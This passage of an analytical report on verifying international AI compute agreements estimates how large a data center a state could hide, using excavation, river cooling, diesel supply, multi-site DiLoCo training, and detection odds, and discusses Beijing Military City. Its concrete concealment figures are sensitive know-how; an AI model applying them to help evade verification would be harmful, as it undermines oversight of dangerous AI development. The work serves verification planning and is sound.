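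Most published figures are for the search limit, because researchers can test it on ordinary data centers. The concealment ceiling matters more to an agreement, but there are only estimates of it.

### Searching for sites that nobody has hidden

The most specific figure, 10 MW, comes from Joshua Clymer's Data Center Classifier (2025), the satellite-image classifier mentioned earlier. It found every site above 10 MW and none below, but Koopmanschap and Barten report only four smaller sites, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Because the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, the classifier could start to fail anywhere in that range.

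Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of larger sites, which makes the perfect score hard to interpret. If there were 10 and the classifier found them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With 30 sites the upper limit would be about 10%, and with 100 sites about 3%. The four misses are also weak evidence, because a classifier that recognizes half of all small sites would miss four in a row about 6% of the time.

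They also give no false-alarm rate. If a verifier scanned a million large buildings and the software wrongly flagged one in a thousand, analysts would have to rule out a thousand buildings.

A bigger sample would settle these points, but it would still include only sites whose owners had no reason to hide them. It would show how often ordinary data centers have visible chillers, generators and substations, but it would provide very little evidence about a river-cooled hall inside a mountain, because the sample would not contain one.

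Koopmanschap and Barten explain the weakening below 10 MW by what stands outside the building. They assume 1 kilowatt per H100e, less than the reference site's 1.5:

| Site | Usual outdoor cooling | How common it is on US commercial buildings | Others with a similar constant load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e, 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers on 3% of buildings up to 18,500 m² and 43% of larger ones | 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide, plus smelters and paper mills |
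| 1,000 H100e, 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers on 3% of buildings, with 19% of all floor space | Large hospitals, hotels, cold stores |
| 100 H100e, 0.1 MW | Small packaged units on a 12 m container | 43% of buildings | Millions of US businesses |

A 10 MW site fits in about 2,000 m², and a row of cooling towers looks odd beside such a small building. The towers are a weaker clue beside a large building, where they would look normal. The percentages are also for the United States, so a verifier would need equivalent figures for the country it was searching.

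Sites have had to be larger for people searching by hand to find them than for Clymer's software to detect them. Epoch AI starts mainly from news, rumors and existing databases, then uses satellite images to confirm what it finds. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that it may miss obscure sites, and that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. Epoch's database covered about 15% of the world's AI computing in November 2025 and covers 46% now, so much of what the first search missed could be found with more work.

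Even a very large site can stay out of the news for a while. Tom's Hardware's *New AI data center buildout being done in secret location* describes a 430 MW project in the southern United States that Applied Digital had started building without announcing its location. The company's chief executive said it was not trying to hide anything. People in the town could see the work, and a satellite could photograph it, so the project does not show that a site this large could be hidden.

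The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* shows how much an analyst can learn when given a site's location. One of its two cases is a 100 MW data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced in April 2025 that the steel structure was complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the frame was only nearing completion in August.

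The other case is xAI's Colossus site in Memphis. The analyst estimated from the size of a new substation that it could supply about 150 MW, which matched the local utility's figure. Estimates from the cooling equipment were much less precise, ranging from 200 to 500 MW for a site with a published capacity of 300 MW.

The analyst concludes that ordinary satellite photographs are suited to tracking construction at known sites of 50 to 100 MW and above, but poorly suited to finding unknown data centers. For example, an image of Ajman from May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units near a housing development, but nothing that points to a data center. The analyst also considers automated detection to be still mostly a concept.

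That is hard to reconcile with a classifier that scored perfectly above 10 MW, unless the tasks differ. Clymer's result comes from a set of test cases. A verifier would have to run the software over a whole country, including all its warehouses and factories, and nobody has published the result of such a search. Thermal images might help, and the Federation of American Scientists suggests testing whether they pick up heat from data halls, chillers and substations.

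### How much disguise adds

Koopmanschap and Barten rate four kinds of search for sites of four sizes, from 100 to 100,000 H100e, with and without deliberate concealment. They also list what each kind requires. Satellites need nobody's permission, aircraft need access to the country's airspace, and studying power use requires the utility's cooperation. The fourth kind gathers information from sources such as informants, building permits and sales records.

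The researchers expect searchers to find most unconcealed sites of 10,000 H100e or more. They cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though the largest would be difficult to hide. Roughly a million chips have not been traced to an owner, and the researchers use that number as a rough upper bound on the size of any one cluster.

They acknowledge that these figures have little support. The 10,000 H100e limit depends on Clymer's analysis alone, intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and active concealment is, they say, under-investigated. Their range is best read as an informed judgment about what a state might manage, not a measurement. They did not estimate the probability that a site of any given size would stay hidden.

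Epoch AI and Scher and Thiergart appear to disagree about whether data centers can be hidden because they have different sizes in mind. Epoch AI argues that gigawatt sites are hard to keep secret. Scher and Thiergart want verifiers to track chips first, because a state could probably hide several clusters of 5,000 chips and use them for one training run. Each cluster would draw 6 MW, about as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart also consider large sites hard to hide, calling 100,000 H100s in one data center "likely detectable".

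Whether a site between 6 MW and a gigawatt could be hidden depends on whether Epoch's reasons that large sites are hard to hide still apply. One reason is that their outdoor cooling equipment is visible, but a site cooled by a river can do without it.

The other reason is that a smaller site needs fewer workers. Dividing Abilene's 3,000 workers equally among its eight buildings gives about 375 per building, and one building is roughly the size of the reference site. If each worker independently had a one in a thousand chance of revealing the project, the chance of at least one doing so would be 95% with 3,000 workers and 31% with 375. The one in a thousand figure is only an illustration, and a cavern would also need miners, but Epoch's argument is clearly weaker at 150 MW than at a gigawatt.

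A state could also hide AI chips in a known data center that others believe is doing different work. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and note that over 80% of data center electricity went to work other than AI in 2024. Satellite images would show that such a building is a data center, but not which chips are inside. Inspectors could check, but some of these buildings house classified government networks, and states would resist letting foreigners in.

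Baker and colleagues propose a related check, borrowed from the International Atomic Energy Agency, in which inspectors compare a building at a declared site with its design documents to make sure it has no hidden rooms. They also expect satellite and infrared images to work best when a verifier can then inspect suspicious sites. The largest site a state could hide would be smaller under an agreement that allowed such inspections than under one that relied on images alone.

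Teague and colleagues judge that a state could hide a data center underwater but would be more likely to put it underground or disguise it as an ordinary industrial building. An underwater site would need pressure hulls from the kind of shipyard that builds full-sized submarines, which only about 14 to 17 countries can build. Repair ships would also have to keep returning to it. A data center disguised as a factory can receive equipment in normal shipments, and its staff can come and go without attracting attention.

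The paper adds that a site on land may be easier to find once it is running, since water conceals a finished capsule well, but that the ease of hiding its construction probably makes up for this. It studies underwater sites in detail and covers the alternatives on land in only a paragraph, so its ranking is better evidence of the seabed's drawbacks than of how large a land site could be.

### What digging, cooling and power allow

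The table scales the earlier estimates for excavation, rivers and fuel to other site sizes, using the middle case for excavation. The river column assumes grid power and gives the lowest seasonal flow that would keep the water from warming by more than 0.3°C. The last column applies only to a site that runs on its own diesel engines. "Newest chips" means those planned for Narvik, at about 0.385 kilowatts of facility power per H100e.

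| Facility power | H100e with H100 chips | H100e with newest chips | Rock to remove | Time to dig | River flow needed | Diesel tankers a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 MW | 10,000 | 39,000 | 45,000 m³ | 5 months | 12 m³/s | 2–3 |
| 50 MW | 33,000 | 130,000 | 150,000 m³ | 8 months | 40 m³/s | 8 |
| 150 MW | 100,000 | 390,000 | 450,000 m³ | 15 months | 120 m³/s | 25 |
| 500 MW | 330,000 | 1.3 million | 1.5 million m³ | 3.5 years | 400 m³/s | 83 |
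| 1,000 MW | 670,000 | 2.6 million | 3 million m³ | 6.5 years | 800 m³/s | 167 |

Power is the tightest limit on a site that generates its own electricity. Eight tankers a day could pass for deliveries to a busy quarry or factory, but 25 a day would be hard to explain, so about 50 MW is a reasonable limit for a site supplied by road. A gas pipeline would avoid the trucks but require a long trench. The engines also multiply the site's heat output. If all of that heat went into the river, the flow listed for 50 MW would support only 20 MW of off-grid computing.

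Cooling usually limits the size of a site with a strong grid connection. In most of a large country, that limit is below 150 MW, because few places have both sound rock and a river that never falls below 120 m³ per second. A very large river or a coast with a good current could absorb a gigawatt of heat, so the limit there is excavation time. At the rate in the table, two years of digging would make room for about 270 MW.

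An existing cavern removes that limit too. One as large as Project 816 could hold about 500 MW at the same density, if the state could bring in that much power without drawing attention to the lines. Underground data centers built openly are far smaller. Lefdal operates 37 MW, and *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller 2026) describes underground facilities as a specialized and expensive niche. The reason is probably commercial, as at Lefdal, rather than physical.

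So a state could build a site of at most roughly 270 MW in a new cavern finished within about two years of digging, and perhaps 500 MW in an old one. The largest site it could hide must be smaller, because others may notice a site that the state is able to build. The broken rock from a 150 MW site would alone form a heap 10 m high covering almost 7 hectares.

A reasonable range for the concealment ceiling is 15 to 150 MW, with 50 MW as a middle estimate. Koopmanschap and Barten, like Scher and Thiergart, treat hidden sites near the lower end as a serious possibility and expect 100,000 H100s, which is the upper end, to be hard to hide. At 50 MW a state would need a medium-sized river, eight months of digging and a grid connection like those many factories have. The upper end is less certain than the lower. It could be too high if intelligence agencies are much better than public researchers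 at finding such sites, and too low if the state finished building before anyone started to look.

Measured in computing, the range is wider, from 10,000 H100e for 15 MW of H100s to 390,000 H100e for 150 MW of the newest chips. The larger figure is about a quarter of the capacity of Colossus 2. The range rises over time if the state can keep getting new chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* shows this trend at an open site. It lists 199,000 H100e on 237 MW of IT power now and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in late 2028, which would be 2.7 times as much computing per megawatt.

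The middle estimate of 33,000 H100e is far below frontier scale if the state has only H100s. But at 10¹⁵ useful operations per second each, they would still exceed a limit of 10²⁵ operations in less than four days and one of 10²⁷ in about a year.

### Beijing Military City

One construction project has prompted speculation about a much larger hidden site. AsiaNews (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that China's army is building a complex of about 600 hectares some 30 km southwest of Beijing. American intelligence officials expect it to be a wartime command center. Guards keep the area closed, and the authorities have banned drones and photography.

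In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster, an energy specialist at the Atlantic Council, proposed that the complex could also hold a data center for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He argued that the site has ample room, that its military purpose explains the heavy security, and that nearby Qinglong Lake could cool the chips and partly mask their heat. His preliminary check, which he described as the work of a non-specialist, found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there. He added that China would try to conceal any such evidence.

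The case for underground construction is stronger, though still uncertain. Newsmax's *US Intel* (2025) quotes Renny Babiarz, a former American government imagery analyst, on "several possible underground facilities" with possible passageways between them. Other experts doubt the ground is suitable for bunkers, according to Xataka On's *Satellite Imagery Reveals the Scale of China's Military Ambitions*, and some think the complex could be an administrative center or a training base.

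The complex has enough space for the reference site, whose 30,000 m² of floor is 0.5% of the complex's area, and Beijing's grid could supply the 150 MW. Cooling is the weak point in Webster's proposal. Each 10 MW of heat would warm a square kilometer of lake by about 0.3°C. To keep warming to that level, the reference site would need a lake of about 14 km², more than twice the area of the whole complex, and Qinglong Lake is far smaller. A lake of 1 km² would warm by about 4°C, and much of it would probably stay free of ice through a Beijing winter while nearby lakes froze.

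The army could use cooling towers instead. A large headquarters would have some anyway, so a cluster of 10 or 20 MW might not stand out. A million H100e would be much harder to accommodate, because even with the newest chips they would need about 385 MW, and the towers would evaporate some 14,000 tonnes of water a day. A huge AGI campus is therefore the least plausible version of the hypothesis, but a cluster big enough to break a strict agreement would fit easily.

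The complex also shows that a state can hide what a site is for even after others discover it. Foreign analysts found the complex while it was under construction but still disagree about the purpose of parts of it. Scher and Thiergart advise states not to put AI data centers in sensitive military facilities, because this would make verification much harder. If China signed an agreement and refused inspectors entry to the complex, the verifier would have to look for a new high-voltage line, an unusual number of cooling towers, or unfrozen water on the lake in January.

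## Splitting one program across several hidden sites

A state that can hide only about 50 MW at one site could build several sites. Whether this lets it run a larger hidden program depends on how much computing the sites lose by working at a distance, how much the duplicate plant and staff cost, and how likely a verifier is to find at least one site.

### Why distance slows training

After each training step, groups of chips pool their gradients, lists of small corrections with one entry per parameter. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of Meta's largest Llama 3, one gradient at 16 bits per entry is 810 gigabytes. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains that the more chips a run uses, the more data has to move each second.

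Distance itself adds little delay, because light crosses 1,000 km of fiber in 5 milliseconds. The capacity of the link is the real constraint. DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a family of methods from Google DeepMind, reduces the traffic by letting each site train alone for a while:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model, θ.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for H steps without contacting the others.
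3. Site m subtracts its new parameters from the starting ones: Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The M sites average their differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M) ÷ M.
5. A second, "outer" optimizer treats Δ as if it were a gradient. It updates θ, carrying over some momentum from earlier rounds, and every site continues from the result.

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated the link that would keep chips computing 95% of the time, in gigabits per second (Gbit/s):

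| Steps between exchanges | 405-billion-parameter model | 671-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (every step) | 324 | 687 |
| 10 | 184 | 391 |
| 100 | 34 | 72 |
| 300 | 13 | 28 |

Newer versions of DiLoCo need less bandwidth because they send the model in pieces while training continues, which spreads out the traffic. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* also describes the exchanges in the original method as "brittle to stragglers", since every site waits for the slowest. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes this wait by having a central program merge updates from whichever sites are ready. A site that has broken down catches up later.

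### How much efficiency the sites lose

Between exchanges the copies drift apart, so the merged model can learn less from the same data. Charles and colleagues found that with eight copies, the model's prediction error was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training at 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. At 10 billion parameters, the error with four copies was 0.3% higher than in ordinary training, and the error with two copies was slightly lower than in ordinary training.

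Closing these small gaps in error takes a much larger percentage increase in computation, because error falls slowly as training grows, roughly as computation to the power −0.048 in these experiments. A 1.1% gap would take about 25% more computation to close, and a 0.3% gap about 6% more. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) draws a less favorable conclusion from the same experiments, that going from one site to eight is like dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every eightfold increase in sites has the same effect, ten sites would need 1.57 times the computation of one, and 10,000 sites about six times.

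The 2026 results are better. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that training split across eight separate groups matched ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion parameters. Average benchmark scores were 64.1% for split training and 64.4% for ordinary training. Scores on individual tests differed more. After further training, one split model scored lower than its conventional counterpart on a knowledge test (18.6% against 21.4%) but higher in mathematics (35.4% against 23.8%). The same team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, which existing connections between data centers can supply.

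The trend suggests the loss keeps shrinking as models grow. But a 671-billion-parameter model is more than fifty times larger than any in these experiments, so 1.57 is a reasonable cautious figure for ten sites on ordinary links.

### Runs across real distances

Companies already split large training runs across data centers, mostly over fast private fiber. Google trained its first Gemini model in several data centers, though Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* notes that their number and distance apart are unclear. Microsoft has signed fiber contracts worth more than $10 billion. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart in 2025.

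That article also works through a much larger case, a 10,000 MW training run spread over 23 American sites on a 4,800 km ring of new fiber. It assumes ordinary training, in which the sites exchange data after every step. Each step takes about 5 seconds, and the exchange has to finish in a quarter of a second, which requires 6 million Gbit/s between neighboring sites. The network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers, and training would take at most 5% longer. The calculation is for an open project, but its assumptions are demanding because all the computing goes into one tightly linked run.

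Burying new fiber costs about $53,000 per kilometer, so 1,000 km would add less than 3% to the price of the reference site's servers. Digging the trench would be more of a problem than paying for it, but a state might not need to dig if it could use an existing network. In late 2025 China opened a 55,000 km research network that links computing centers in 40 cities. Gizmodo's *China Launches 34,175-Mile AI Network That Acts Like One Massive Supercomputer* (2025) quotes the network's director as saying it achieves 98% of a single center's efficiency, though that figure must depend heavily on the job. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) describes a test transfer that moved 72 terabytes in 1.6 hours, or about 100 Gbit/s. That rate is enough to train the 671-billion-parameter model in the table if the sites exchange results every 100 steps, but not for ordinary training.

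As of December 2025, the largest runs over the public internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thousandth as many as the largest conventional runs. The biggest active network, Templar, sustained 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, about what 900 H100e would deliver. Even at that rate, a run would pass a limit of 10²⁴ operations in 13 days.

### Work that splits easily

Much of AI development doesn't require sites to exchange gradients. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task such as a math problem, software scores them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Separate sites can generate the attempts if they occasionally receive an updated copy of the model, and they send back mostly text. At 8 bits per parameter, a 671-billion-parameter model takes nine minutes to send over a 10 Gbit/s link, and the sites can generate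 attempts with a version two to five updates old.

INTELLECT-2, a reinforcement learning run that the company Prime Intellect spread over more than 800 machines, used four times as much computing to generate attempts as to train on them. Experiments and running finished models are even easier to split across sites. A test of a new training method often fits in one small site, and a copy of a finished model may need a rack or less.

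If splitting raises the cost of tightly linked work to 1.57 times and leaves the rest unchanged, the average cost depends on the mix:

cost = loosely linked share + 1.57 × tightly linked share

If none of a program's work is loosely linked, splitting it across ten sites takes 57% more computing than running it at one. The extra computing falls to 29% if half the work is loosely linked, and to 11% if four fifths is, as in INTELLECT-2. Epoch AI expects much of the computing in a 10,000 MW project to go to attempts and to generating training data. As the share of such work grows, a ceiling on the size of each site limits the program less.

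### Repairs

Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or 3.8 a day per 1,000 servers of eight chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower rate of 2.3 for a later Meta job on about 32,000 chips. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) counts 17 failures in 55 days on 504 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, a higher rate of 4.9 a day per 1,000 servers.

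Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on a cluster of 100,000 chips. If every chip had to stop for ten minutes each time, the cluster would do useful work only 44% of the time. Letting groups of a few thousand chips fail and restart separately raises this to 80%. Smaller clusters lose less time to failures. ByteDance kept 9,600 chips, about as many as a 15 MW site would hold, doing useful work 97% of the time over three months while detecting 38,236 explicit failures, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). A program split across ten sites that recover separately would therefore regain some of the efficiency it loses because the sites are far apart.

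Technicians still have to reach the machines. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions in Meta's later job. If each of those put one server permanently out of action, a sealed site would lose 0.18% of its servers a day at Meta's measured rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, or 0.5% at one failure every 18 minutes per 100,000 chips. Over a 90-day run, the site would lose between 8% and 20% of its computing. After a year, between half and four fifths of its servers would be out of action. The actual losses could be smaller, because a reboot fixes many faults, or larger, because one failed switch can cut off many healthy servers.

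The network repairs that Teague and colleagues emphasize may be a small part of the work. In Meta's later job, switches and cables caused only 5% of interruptions, while the chips' memory caused 23%, so a hidden site on land would mostly need people to swap servers. It might also need outside experts, and a covert program could not easily call in its suppliers. Lablup describes a storage bottleneck that slowed a run on 60 servers but did not appear in tests on two to four, and five organizations worked together to diagnose it.

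### One site or ten

Suppose a state has 100,000 H100e and can put them in one 150 MW site or ten 15 MW sites.

Buildings, land and utility works for one large site cost about $1 billion. Under a common engineering rule, a plant's cost rises with its capacity to the power 0.6, so ten small sites would cost 2.5 times as much as one large site with the same total capacity. Data centers consist largely of repeated modules, so an exponent of 0.9 may be closer, and the ten sites would then cost 1.3 times as much. Splitting the site would therefore add $0.3 billion to $1.5 billion. Scher and Thiergart's illustrative 30% increase in the cost of the whole project would add $0.9 billion.

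**Spares.** If a failure occurs somewhere in the program every 18 minutes and each one removes a server for a week, a single site needs about 615 spare servers to have enough 99% of the time. Ten small sites need about 74 each, or 740 in total, and the extra 125 servers cost $20 million. Lablup's cluster kept a similar proportion of spares, with three for 60 servers in use.

No source gives staffing figures for hidden sites. The table uses an assumed staff of 120 for the large site and 30 for each small one, which is about the minimum for guards, operators and technicians working in shifts.

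| | One 150 MW site | Ten 15 MW sites |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and plant | $1 billion | $1.3–2.5 billion |
| Spare servers | 615 | 740 |
| Staff | 120 | 300 |
| River flow needed at each site | 120 m³/s | 12 m³/s |
| Time to dig | 15 months | 5 months, if crews dig all ten at once |
| Equivalent H100e in one run, dedicated fiber | 100,000 | 95,000 |
| Equivalent H100e in one run, ordinary links | – | 64,000 |
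| Equivalent H100e if four fifths of the work is loosely linked, ordinary links | 100,000 | 90,000 |

The last three rows leave out time lost to faults. If the large site does useful work 80% of the time and the small ones 97%, ten sites on ordinary links do 78% as much work in a single training run as one large site, instead of 64%. A state that can pay for the chips can therefore afford to split its program. It also has many more locations to choose from, because a river a tenth the size is enough for each site.

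### The chance that all ten stay hidden

More sites give a verifier more chances. If it finds each site independently with probability p over the life of the program, the chance that all ten stay hidden is (1 − p)¹⁰:

| Chance of finding each site | All ten stay hidden | At least nine stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 98% |
| 5% | 60% | 91% |
| 10% | 35% | 74% |

Splitting makes a first discovery less likely only if the chance of finding the single 150 MW site is higher than the chance of finding at least one of the ten small sites. The break-even points are an 18%, 40% or 65% chance of finding the large site. Losing one small site removes only a tenth of the program's chips, but a single confirmed site may give the other parties all the proof they need to respond.

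Discoveries of different sites would probably not be independent, partly because nobody knows how good the verifier is. A verifier that misses one site may well miss the others for the same reason. If p, the chance of discovering each site, is equally likely to be 2% or 18%, its average is 10%, but the chance that all ten sites stay hidden is 48%, compared with 35% if p were known to be 10%.

People and suppliers shared between sites make the program harder to hide. Baker and colleagues observe that the success of whistleblower programs depends on how many accomplices a cheater has and how loyal they are. Ten sites need more accomplices than one, and some of them, such as the engineers who run the network, would know about several sites. If there is a 10% chance that an insider exposes the whole program, the 82% in the table falls to 74%. An insider could also expose a single site, but it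 would have fewer insiders.

Finding one site could also lead analysts to the others, through a fiber route, a purchasing record or a building design they now recognize. This doesn't change the chance that all ten stay hidden, but it makes the right-hand column of the table too optimistic.

Splitting further brings diminishing returns. A hundred sites of 1.5 MW on ordinary links would deliver about 41,000 H100e in a tightly linked run. Each site could have only a 0.2% chance of being found for the whole set to have the same 82% chance of staying hidden.

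Splitting a program also doesn't help against a verifier that counts chips, an approach Scher and Thiergart recommend. An unexplained gap of 100,000 chips in sales and factory records is the same size whether the chips are at one site or ten.

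## Construction delay and the pace of frontier AI

Building underground or splitting a program across sites affects when a state can switch on its chips, but not how many it owns. How far a late start sets the state back depends mainly on how much the rest of the world's computing grows in the meantime.

### How long open sites take

xAI got Colossus 1 in Memphis running in 122 days, the fastest on record for a large AI site. It had moved into an empty factory, so it did not have to put up a building. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* treats that speed as an exception and puts the usual time for a data center of that cost at one to two years. xAI was also quick with Colossus 2, where Epoch AI records no computing at the end of February 2025 and about 280,000 H100 equivalents in mid-October, less than eight months later.

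Carnegie Endowment worked out averages for 20 large American sites. Those that relied mainly on their own power plants took 13 months to begin operating, and those on the public grid took 25. Carnegie raised these figures to 18 and 30 months for future projects, because queues for grid connections have grown and the sample may favor fast builders. Its estimates for a typical 100 MW site, averaged over both kinds of power supply, vary a good deal by country:

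| Country | Months to first operation |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

Carnegie assumes the site then needs another year to reach full capacity. It did not model China but notes that the Chinese government can override local opposition and speed up permits, so an open site there could plausibly match the American times.

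Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the build time for gigawatt campuses at about 2.1 years. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years among the sites Epoch tracks. Builders often wait longest for electrical equipment. Quartz (2026) puts the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks and the time to plan and build new transmission lines at five to ten years.

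Open construction is faster than press reports make it sound. The press has reported that half of the American data centers due in 2026 face delay or cancellation, but the research firm SemiAnalysis objects that nearly all of the projects in that count were early announcements and nobody had started building them.

The first building at Abilene took sixteen months to build by Epoch's dates and thirteen by Carnegie's. Sixteen months is a fair baseline for building the reference site openly, though a builder in a hurry could finish sooner.

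### The extra months

A hidden site has to go through some steps that an open site skips, but many of them can overlap. For the reference site in a new cavern, using the middle case for excavation, the main steps are:

| Step | Months | What can happen at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Digging the access tunnel | 4 | Ordering all equipment |
| Digging the halls | 11 | Building the water intake and power plant |
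| Installing racks, cooling and cables | 5–12 | Some digging in other halls |
| Waiting for diesel or gas engines | 8–19 | All the digging |
| Waiting for large transformers | about 29 | All the digging and most of the installation |

The shorter installation time comes from Epoch AI, which allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation at an open site. A cavern would probably take longer, because crews there can't install pumps and transformers beside the building while others finish the roof.

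Digging and installation together take 20 to 27 months, or 4 to 11 months more than the open baseline. Off-grid power adds no delay if the engines arrive before the halls are ready. New gas turbines from a sold-out factory, or a reactor, would take longer than the cavern. Transformers could also delay the site, unless the state orders them early or makes its own.

Secrecy slows construction because managers have to vet workers, limit truck traffic and do without some outside specialists. There is no published figure for this slowdown, but if everything on the site took 25 to 50% longer, the cavern would open after 25 to 40 months, making the extra delay nine months to two years.

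Smaller sites cause less delay. A 15 MW cavern takes about five months to dig, so it could open in 10 to 17 months at normal speed, or 13 to 26 with the same slowdown for secrecy. A dry mine with a good power line could be ready sooner.

### How delay shrinks a site

Suppose the frontier grows by a factor of g each year and hiding delays a site by d extra years. By the time it opens, the frontier is g^d times larger than it would have been without the delay, so:

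relative size with the delay = relative size without it ÷ g^d

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. At that rate, two extra years of construction reduce a site's computing relative to the frontier by a factor of 2.5², or about 6, so a site that would have opened with a tenth of the frontier's computing opens with about a sixtieth.

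Other measures of the frontier grow faster:

| What the state is trying to keep up with | Growth per year | Loss from 6 months' delay | Loss from 1 year | Loss from 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip capacity sold | 2.5× | 1.6× | 2.5× | 6× |
| Largest single site, in H100e | 3.3× | 1.8× | 3.3× | 11× |
| Largest training runs | 5× | 2.2× | 5× | 25× |

The growth rate for the largest site is the least certain. When Epoch AI varied its estimates of site capacities and opening dates, the rate mostly fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times per year, which would make the two-year loss a factor of 5 to 26.

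Growth is also uneven. Epoch expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, so a short delay now would barely change the reference site's size relative to the largest site. It then expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100e in January 2028. The reference site, now a fifteenth the size of Colossus 2, would be a thirty-seventh the size of Hyperion.

The fivefold annual growth in training compute is unlikely to last, because part of it comes from longer training runs. Epoch AI finds that runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year and will soon reach a useful limit of about nine months. Once runs stop lengthening, growth falls to about 3.6-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.4), and a two-year delay leaves a state behind by a factor of about 13 in training compute.

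Chip supply also limits how fast the largest training runs can grow. If they grow fivefold a year while the world's total computing grows 2.5-fold, their share of the total doubles every year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that the leading companies' computing can keep growing faster than the world total for a few years, but that total chip production will then limit it. A delay that begins in 2028 may therefore set a state back less than the bottom row of the table suggests.

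Construction time may also slow frontier AI progress. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. Under its 2025 projection, this would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

The formula assumes that the state's chips are the same whether the site opens on time or late, but a state that waits to buy them until the site is ready gets better ones. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, so the same money would buy 2.2 times as much computing after a two-year delay. This would reduce the loss against 2.5-fold annual growth from a factor of 6 to a factor of 2.8, but only if the state can still buy chips then.

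### If an agreement stops the frontier

Many agreements would change g, the frontier's yearly growth factor. If the parties freeze the frontier, g is 1, so g^d is 1 however long the delay d. If they only slow growth to 1.5-fold a year, g^d is 2.25 for a two-year delay.

A state that cheats can therefore catch up under a freeze, even if its hidden site takes years to build. A 50 MW site with 33,000 H100e that opens three years after the parties sign could repeat the computation behind Grok 4 in 6 to 14 months, depending on how efficiently the chips work. If the agreement had capped everyone else at 10²⁴ operations, this run would be 500 times larger than any legal one. Opening the site two years earlier would not change that ratio.

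The AI Futures Project's Plan A tries to avoid this problem. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, one participant explains that algorithms spread to covert projects but computing power does not. The plan therefore restricts algorithmic progress and lets declared computing keep growing. If the world's total computing grew 2.5-fold a year, a secret program that had 1% of it at signing and got no new chips would have about 0.16% two years later.

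The same article cites Tom Davidson's objection that Plan A adds "dry tinder", a growing stock of computing that its owners could quickly turn to forbidden research if the deal broke down. A freeze on computing would leave less of it to misuse in a breakout, but would give a slow covert program more time to become important.

### What happens while the state waits

An open developer usually receives its chips near the end of construction, as the Carnegie Endowment notes, so a delay leaves little money tied up in idle hardware. A state that expects an agreement to cut off its supply has to buy chips first and store them. Storage does the chips little physical harm, but they fall behind newer models. After two years in a warehouse, chips that cost $2 billion would do as much work as new ones costing about $900 million.

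A covert program could lose its supply of new chips completely. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if an agreement tracks every new chip from the factory onward, verifiers need to look for hidden computing only at the start, because no more can enter afterwards. The program would then also have to store all its spares before the state signed. As an illustration, if 5% of its servers failed beyond repair each year, 77% would be left after five years, and at 10% a year, 59% would be left. Companies replace chips and servers every three to six years, but often because newer ones earn more, which would matter less to a program that could not get them.

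Each added month also gives searchers more time. The next table shows the chance that a site stays hidden through construction and one year of operation, if the risk of discovery is the same every year:

| Yearly chance of discovery | Opens after 16 months | Opens after 27 months | Opens after 40 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 71% | 63% |
| 30% | 44% | 31% | 21% |

In practice, the risk of detection would change over time. It is probably highest while crews are digging and moving equipment, so slow construction adds more risk than slow training. It could also rise over the years as verifiers get better sensors and more people learn about the program. A state that waits until it can reach a frozen frontier is assuming that neither will happen quickly.

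### Better algorithms for the same chips

Better training methods let a fixed stock of chips do more each year. If efficiency keeps improving at its historical rate of about threefold a year, then after three years 33,000 H100e will do what about 900,000 could do with today's methods. At twofold a year they would match about 260,000, and at fivefold about 4 million.

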